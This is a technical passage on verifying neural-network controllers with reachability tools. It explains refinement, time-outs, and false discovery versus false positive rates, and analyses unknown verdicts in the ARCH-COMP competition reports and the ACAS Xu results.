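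If pieces of width $w$ give a surplus of about $Cw^p$, clearing a flag with margin $m$ takes about $(C/m)^{d/p}$ pieces for an initial set of width 1 in each of $d$ variables. With $C=1$, $m=0.01$ and $d=4$, that is $10^8$ pieces if the surplus shrinks in proportion to the width ($p=1$). It is $10^4$ if the surplus shrinks with the square of the width ($p=2$), as the error in a linear approximation of a smooth activation function does. Halving the margin multiplies the number of pieces by 16 for $p=1$ and by 4 for $p=2$. Guided splitting can avoid much of this work because only the pieces whose trajectories pass near the unsafe set have to be so small.

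When the margin is zero, any finite number of pieces may be too few. A safe system has a positive margin if the horizon is bounded, the controller is continuous, and both the initial set and the unsafe set include their boundaries, because the reachable set then includes its boundary too. Refinement will then eventually succeed, provided that the surplus shrinks to zero as the pieces get smaller.

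Controllers that choose among a few commands can violate the continuity condition. The aircraft in the earlier example climbs 110 feet if it is level with or above the intruder, and otherwise descends 110 feet. Suppose that every position from 110 feet below the intruder to 100 feet above it is unsafe. An aircraft that starts just below the intruder ends up just more than 110 feet below it, so trajectories come arbitrarily close to the unsafe set without entering it. However finely a tool splits the starting positions into boxes that include their endpoints, one box contains both the position level with the intruder and positions just below it. The tool therefore has to allow a descent from the level position, which ends exactly 110 feet below the intruder, so splitting never removes the false alarm.

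A specification can also create a zero margin. In the cruise control benchmark, the distance between the cars is unsafe only if it is strictly less than the safe distance. A car at exactly the safe distance would be safe, but any over-approximation in the enclosure would raise a flag.

Long horizons make refinement harder because the surplus grows at every step. In the scalar loop with interval bounds, splitting the initial set into 1,000 equal pieces is enough to prove ten steps safe, but proving 50 steps safe would take about $8\times10^{18}$ pieces.

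Shen and Chou found a similar effect when they analysed a quadrotor with a neural controller over horizons up to five times as long as in their main tests. For 42 percent of the runs, the computed set grew without limit. Splitting the starting ranges of the quadrotor's three orientation angles reduced this to 24 percent. For runs with finite sets, the median volume at the longest horizon fell from 18.6 to 6.2 times the volume of the sampled set.

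### What a time-out says

If a tool reaches its time limit before it finds a proof or a violation, the system may be safe or unsafe. The time-out shows only that the tool did not finish with these settings on this computer. A small margin, many uncertain variables, a long horizon or a real violation can each cause a time-out.

Whether a tool proves the less robust double pendulum safe can depend on the time limit. JuliaReach took about 40 minutes to prove it safe in 2025, and 14 minutes on the same hardware in 2026, after a rewrite of its Taylor model libraries. With a 30-minute limit, it would have timed out in 2025 and succeeded in 2026. CORA returned "unknown" after 5.6 seconds, which, like a timeout, doesn't show whether the system is safe.

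Work done before a time-out can still be useful. If the tool was splitting the initial set, the pieces it had proved safe remain safe, and only the rest need further analysis. Some tools also use solvers that can return a valid bound when they run out of time. In the FABRIC experiments, each solver call had a time limit, and the sets came from the bounds the solver had certified by then. These sets were looser than they would have been with more time, but they were still over-approximations, so any safety proof based on them would be valid.

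Suppose the unsafe set contains every position of 10 or more, and the solver is looking for the highest position the system could reach. When time runs out, the best solution it has found is 8.2, and it has proved that no solution exceeds 10.6. The flag stays, because the true maximum could be on either side of 10. If the solver had brought its bound below 10, it could have stopped there and cleared the flag without finding the exact maximum. If it had found a solution above 10, the analyst would still have had to confirm it by simulating the real system.

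How a bound changes during refinement can help an analyst decide whether to continue. Suppose the upper bound on a position is 10.6 with the whole initial set, 10.3 with pieces half as wide, and 10.15 with pieces a quarter as wide. If the improvement keeps halving with each split, the bound will settle near 10.0. A flag warning that the position may exceed 10.05 would then probably be false, and two more halvings should clear it. A flag at 9.9 would probably survive any amount of splitting, so searching for a real violation would make more sense. This extrapolation is not a proof, because the improvement might not keep halving.

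## How often flags turn out to be false

An analyst who can neither confirm nor clear a flag may want to know how likely it is to be false. For that, the analyst needs the false discovery rate, which is the share of flags that are false. It is easy to confuse with the false positive rate, which is the share of safe cases that a tool flags and so measures how precise the tool is. A tool can have a low false positive rate even when most of its flags are false.

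### How rare violations make most flags false

Suppose an analyst cuts an initial set into 1,000 cells and analyses each one separately. In 20 cells, at least one starting state leads to a real violation. A sound tool flags all 20, because it never certifies an unsafe cell. If it also flags 98 of the 980 safe cells, its false positive rate is 10 percent, but 98 of its 118 flags are false, so its false discovery rate is 83 percent.

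In general, if a share $p$ of the cases is unsafe and the tool has a false positive rate $a$, the false discovery rate is

$$\frac{a(1-p)}{p+a(1-p)}.$$

The table keeps $a$ at 10 percent and changes only the number of unsafe cells.

| Unsafe cells out of 1,000 | False flags | All flags | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 101 | 99% |
| 20 | 98 | 118 | 83% |
| 200 | 80 | 280 | 29% |
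| 500 | 50 | 550 | 9% |

Even with a more precise tool, a large share of flags can be false. With 20 unsafe cells and about 1,000 safe ones, cutting the false positive rate from 10 percent to 1 percent still leaves about 10 false flags out of 30. If the system has no violations, every flag is false, however precise the tool is.

Simulating first also changes the false discovery rate. If random runs find violations in 15 of the 20 unsafe cells, the tool reports those cells as falsified and raises flags only on the remaining 5 and on the 98 safe cells. The rate rises from 83 to 95 percent, although the enclosures are unchanged.

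The false discovery rate also depends on what counts as one case. If the tool analyses all 1,000 cells as a single set, it raises one flag, and that flag is real. Both ways of counting are valid, but a false discovery rate means little without the size of the regions.

### The unknown verdicts of 2026

The annual competition is one of the few places where several tools analyse the same systems, so one tool's proof can show that another tool's failure was a false alarm. The 12 benchmarks give 23 instances, since some have several controllers or starting conditions. Sasaki and colleagues' tables for 2026 contain 68 verdicts, of which 43 are verified, 20 falsified and 5 unknown. A sixth failure is reported only in the text, where JuliaReach could not verify the standard navigation controller.

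| Tool without a verdict | Instance | Result from other tools |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | Double pendulum, less robust controller | CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved it |
| CORA | Spacecraft docking | None |
| CROWN-Reach | CartPole | CORA proved it from a smaller initial set only |
| JuliaReach | Quadrotor | CORA and CROWN-Reach proved it |
| JuliaReach | Spacecraft docking | None |
| JuliaReach | Navigation, standard controller | CORA and CROWN-Reach proved it |

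Other tools proved three of the six and falsified none. The other three concern two benchmarks, docking and full-size CartPole, that are still open. If all six count as flags, at least half are false, and possibly all. A stricter count would add CORA on full-size CartPole, another open case.

The same results give a rough false positive rate for each tool. For 14 of the 23 instances, at least one tool that models the sampled controller has proved that the specification holds. The table shows how many of these 14 instances each tool attempted and how many it failed to prove. NNV did not take part in 2026, so its row uses the results for the same benchmarks in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025).

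| Tool | Provable instances attempted | Not proved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 0 | 0% |
| CORA | 14 | 1 | 7% |
| JuliaReach | 13 | 2 | 15% |
| NNV (2025) | 14 | 5 | 36% |

These shares are probably too low, because an instance enters the table only if some tool proved it safe. If docking and full-size CartPole are also safe, CROWN-Reach's share becomes 1 in 15 and NNV's becomes 7 in 16.

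The table leaves out immrax because its version of the benchmarks has continuous feedback. The 2025 report contains the same contradiction about immrax and attitude control as the 2026 report. The benchmark's description may be partly responsible, because it defines the unsafe set and then gives the aim as showing that the specification "does not hold". A cross might therefore mean a successful proof. The count of unknown verdicts is the same either way.

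### The same benchmarks since 2023

The competition began in 2019 with five benchmarks. According to Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2023), in *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report*, that year's three tools verified fewer than two benchmarks each on average. By the same report's count, the tools "successfully verified" 60 percent of instances in 2021, 75 percent in 2022 and 78.3 percent in 2023.

The 2023 figure matches 47 out of 60 results (three tools times 20 instances), and the 47 has to include falsified instances as well as proofs. Of the 13 missing results, 7 are unknown verdicts and the other 6 appear to be VerticalCAS instances for which JuliaReach gave no verdict. The missing 21.7 percent is therefore not a false positive rate.

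The next table shows the unknown verdicts since 2023, the first year all the tools ran on the same hardware. It includes failures that appear only in the text of the reports. The 2024 figures come from Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2024), in *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*, and leave out GoTube, a statistical tool.

| Year | Unknown | Proved by another tool | Falsified by another tool | Still open |
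|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 2024 | 15 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| 2025 | 14 | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| 2026 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Adding up the rows would count the same failures several times, because every unknown verdict from the other three years also appears in 2024. The four years contain only 15 different pairs of tool and instance with an unknown verdict. Of these, 9 were false alarms, or at least failures on systems that meet their specification, 1 involved a real violation, and 5 are unresolved.

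The drop from 14 to 6 in 2026 doesn't show that the tools improved, because NNV, which accounted for 8 of the 14, did not return. During these four years, a tool replaced its own unknown verdict with a proof only once, when CORA proved the standard navigation controller correct in 2025. That proof used recursive splitting and took 423 seconds. In 2024, CORA had stopped after 8 seconds without finding a violating run. CROWN-Reach proved the controller correct that year, so CORA's failure was due to loose enclosures.

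The same thing happened in two earlier cases. In 2023, NNV verified two TORA instances that it had not verified in 2022, after its developers tightened its plant enclosures and added faster methods for the network. CORA could not verify the quadrotor with linear bounds on every neuron, but succeeded once it refined the bounds on some of them.

Only NNV's unknown verdict on the more robust double pendulum, in 2024 and 2025, corresponded to a real violation. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each falsified that instance in about five seconds or less, so not all of NNV's failures were due to looseness.

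Docking has stayed open since 2023, but JuliaReach can now prove it for a much larger part of the initial set. In 2023, its proof covered positions between 87 and 89 and velocities within ±0.01, about 4 millionths of the set's volume. Since 2024, it has covered a quarter. The reports do not explain the change.

The evidence on CartPole is a little stronger. GoTube builds a tube around the trajectories from a ball of starting states by solving optimisation problems over the time horizon. It does not pass errors from one time step to the next, but its guarantee holds only with a chosen confidence, 90 percent in the competition. GoTube verified CartPole from the full initial set. Its verdicts also matched those of the sound tools on all 21 instances that at least one of them had decided. The unknown verdicts on CartPole are therefore probably due to looseness. For docking, GoTube verified only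 an initial set with half the radius.

Some verdicts changed because the benchmarks did. In 2023, the single pendulum could start at an angle of up to 1.2 radians, and all three tools found a violation. The limit is now 1.175 radians, and every tool that models the sampled controller and has tried the benchmark verifies it. The less robust double pendulum also went from falsified in 2023 to verified in 2024 under a new specification. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues say they changed some benchmarks to make them more challenging. A tool needs only one violating run to falsify an unsafe benchmark, but it needs a tight enclosure to verify a safe one that is close to failing. Benchmarks with such thin margins raise the false positive rate of every tool that attempts them.

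### Why the tally is not a general rate

Nine out of ten resolved cases were not real violations, but this figure doesn't carry over to flags in general.

The tools remove most real violations from their flags by searching for them first. Of the 21 instances that the sound tools have decided, 7 are unsafe, and in 2026 every tool that attempted one of those 7 falsified it. Developers also know many of the answers in advance. In 2023, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues acknowledged that developers had to tune settings by hand and hard-code counterexamples. An analyst with a new system doesn't have those answers. A tool that skips the search would return these violations as flags.

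Tuning lowers the number of false alarms too. Sasaki and colleagues note that CORA's developers adjusted its parameters for all the benchmarks in 2026, and JuliaReach uses slightly different settings for each problem. The 2024 report proposed a comparison on unseen benchmarks without tuning, but the 2025 and 2026 competitions reused the 12 benchmarks of 2024. Someone who runs the same tools on a new system with default settings would probably see more false alarms than the tally suggests.

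An unknown verdict can also mean that the tool failed to prove the system reaches its goal, since the quadrotor, the unicycle car, CartPole and the navigation robot all have to reach one. Only 7 of the 15 pairs have a pure safety condition. Of these, 3 are false, 1 is real and 3 are open (all docking). Even for these 7, the reports don't always show whether the enclosure barely touched the unsafe set or grew without limit.

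Some unknown verdicts may not come from an enclosure. All eight of NNV's unknown verdicts in the 2024 table have a running time of 0.000 seconds, which suggests that NNV did not attempt those instances in the official run. A year later, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues attributed NNV's missing results to the looseness of its method.

Missing rows also make failures hard to count. In 2024, JuliaReach's table had no unknown verdicts because it listed the quadrotor and docking as verified for smaller initial sets and omitted the standard navigation controller. The three failures appear only in the text. The 2026 results for immrax cover 6 of the 23 instances. Sasaki and colleagues do not explain why the other 17 are missing. immrax may have failed on them, been unable to represent them or not been run on them.

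Finally, the sample is tiny. All three resolved cases in 2026 were false, but a false discovery rate of only 37 percent would produce that result about one time in 20, since $0.37^3\approx0.05$. The cases are also not independent, as this calculation assumes, because two of the three come from JuliaReach and any looseness in its method can affect both.

None of the four competition reports gives a general false discovery rate, and none of the studies described in earlier sections measures one. To measure one, researchers would have to fix a tool's settings in advance, run it on a defined population of systems, and follow every flag until they had either a proof or a validated violation.

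### Flags on the ACAS Xu networks

Clavière and colleagues studied something close to such a population, one defined set of aircraft encounters. If every encounter is in fact safe, the 9.7 percent of starting states that they could not prove safe is the false positive rate. They did not follow up the unproved states, so the false discovery rate cannot be calculated from their results.

In contrast to the competition results, Bak and Tran eventually found a real collision in the original system in each of the three speed ranges where the rounded system was unsafe.

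These results differ from the tally partly because most of the competition's unresolved cases concern controllers that turned out to be correct, while the ACAS Xu networks do cause collisions. The methods also differ. Loose enclosures cause few of the alarms in Bak and Tran's search, and Bak and Tran kept refining the grid after a safe replay, whereas the competition tools stop at "unknown".

Counting states instead of regions can make the same result look very different. In Bak and Tran's level encounters, about 1 random run in 88,000 ended in a collision. If collisions were equally common among the starting states that Clavière and colleagues analysed, about 1 in 8,500 of the unproved states would lead to one. More than 99.9 percent of the unproved states would then be safe, but the flag on any box containing an unsafe state would still be correct. This is only an illustration, since the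 two studies cover different encounters. The true share of unproved states that lead to a collision may be lower, because the ownship in the analysis by Clavière and colleagues flew faster than in any of Bak and Tran's random collisions.

### Tightness measures

Papers on reachability tools rarely count flags. They usually report how tightly the enclosure fits a set of simulated states. Some use the looseness measure of Everett and colleagues, replacing areas with volumes when there are more than two variables. Others report the plain ratio of the volumes, or compare widths one variable at a time.

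Volume ratios are hard to compare between systems with different numbers of variables. An enclosure that is 10 percent too wide in every variable has 1.21 times the true volume with two variables and 3.14 times with 12. The $d$-th root of this ratio, where $d$ is the number of variables, gives an average widening per variable. This makes the comparison fairer, but the average can still hide one variable that is far too wide.

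The samples also underestimate the reachable set, so even a perfect enclosure looks loose. Suppose that a position is the sum of six independent starting values, each between −1 and 1. The true range is ±6, but a run comes near 6 only if all six values are near 1 at once. For $t\le2$, the probability that a uniformly random run ends above $6-t$ is

$$\frac{t^6}{6!\cdot2^6}=\frac{t^6}{46{,}080}.$$

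Setting this to 1 in 1,000 gives $t\approx1.9$, so the highest of 1,000 runs is typically around 4.1, and the exact range would appear about 46 percent too wide. With a million runs, the highest is around 5.4, and the exact range still appears about 11 percent too wide. Simulating from the corners of the initial set would find the true range in this example, but not in every system.

More basically, these measures ignore the unsafe set. Suppose the true range of a position is $[0,1]$ and positions of 1.1 or more are unsafe. One tool computes $[-5,1.05]$ and another computes $[-0.1,1.2]$. The first enclosure is nearly five times as wide, but only the second raises a false alarm. In a real case, Everett and colleagues proved a double integrator safe with an enclosure that, after splitting, had about 21 times the area of the box around the samples.

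The false positive rate depends on how tight the enclosures are and how close the safe cases come to the unsafe set. Let $e$ be how far the enclosure extends past the true reachable set toward the unsafe set, and let the margin $m$ be the distance between the true reachable set and the unsafe set. The tool raises a false alarm on a safe case when $m\le e$, so the false positive rate is the share of safe cases that meet this condition. If $e$ is 0.05, the rate is 5 percent when the margins are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 50 percent when they are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. The false discovery rate, which is the share of flags that are false, also depends on the share of cases that are unsafe.

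Rober and How's experiment with enlarged obstacles comes closer to providing what this calculation needs, because it measures looseness as a distance to the unsafe region. The results show which obstacle sizes would make each method raise a false alarm for their robot and its path. A general rate would also require knowing how often real obstacles lie that close to a robot's path.
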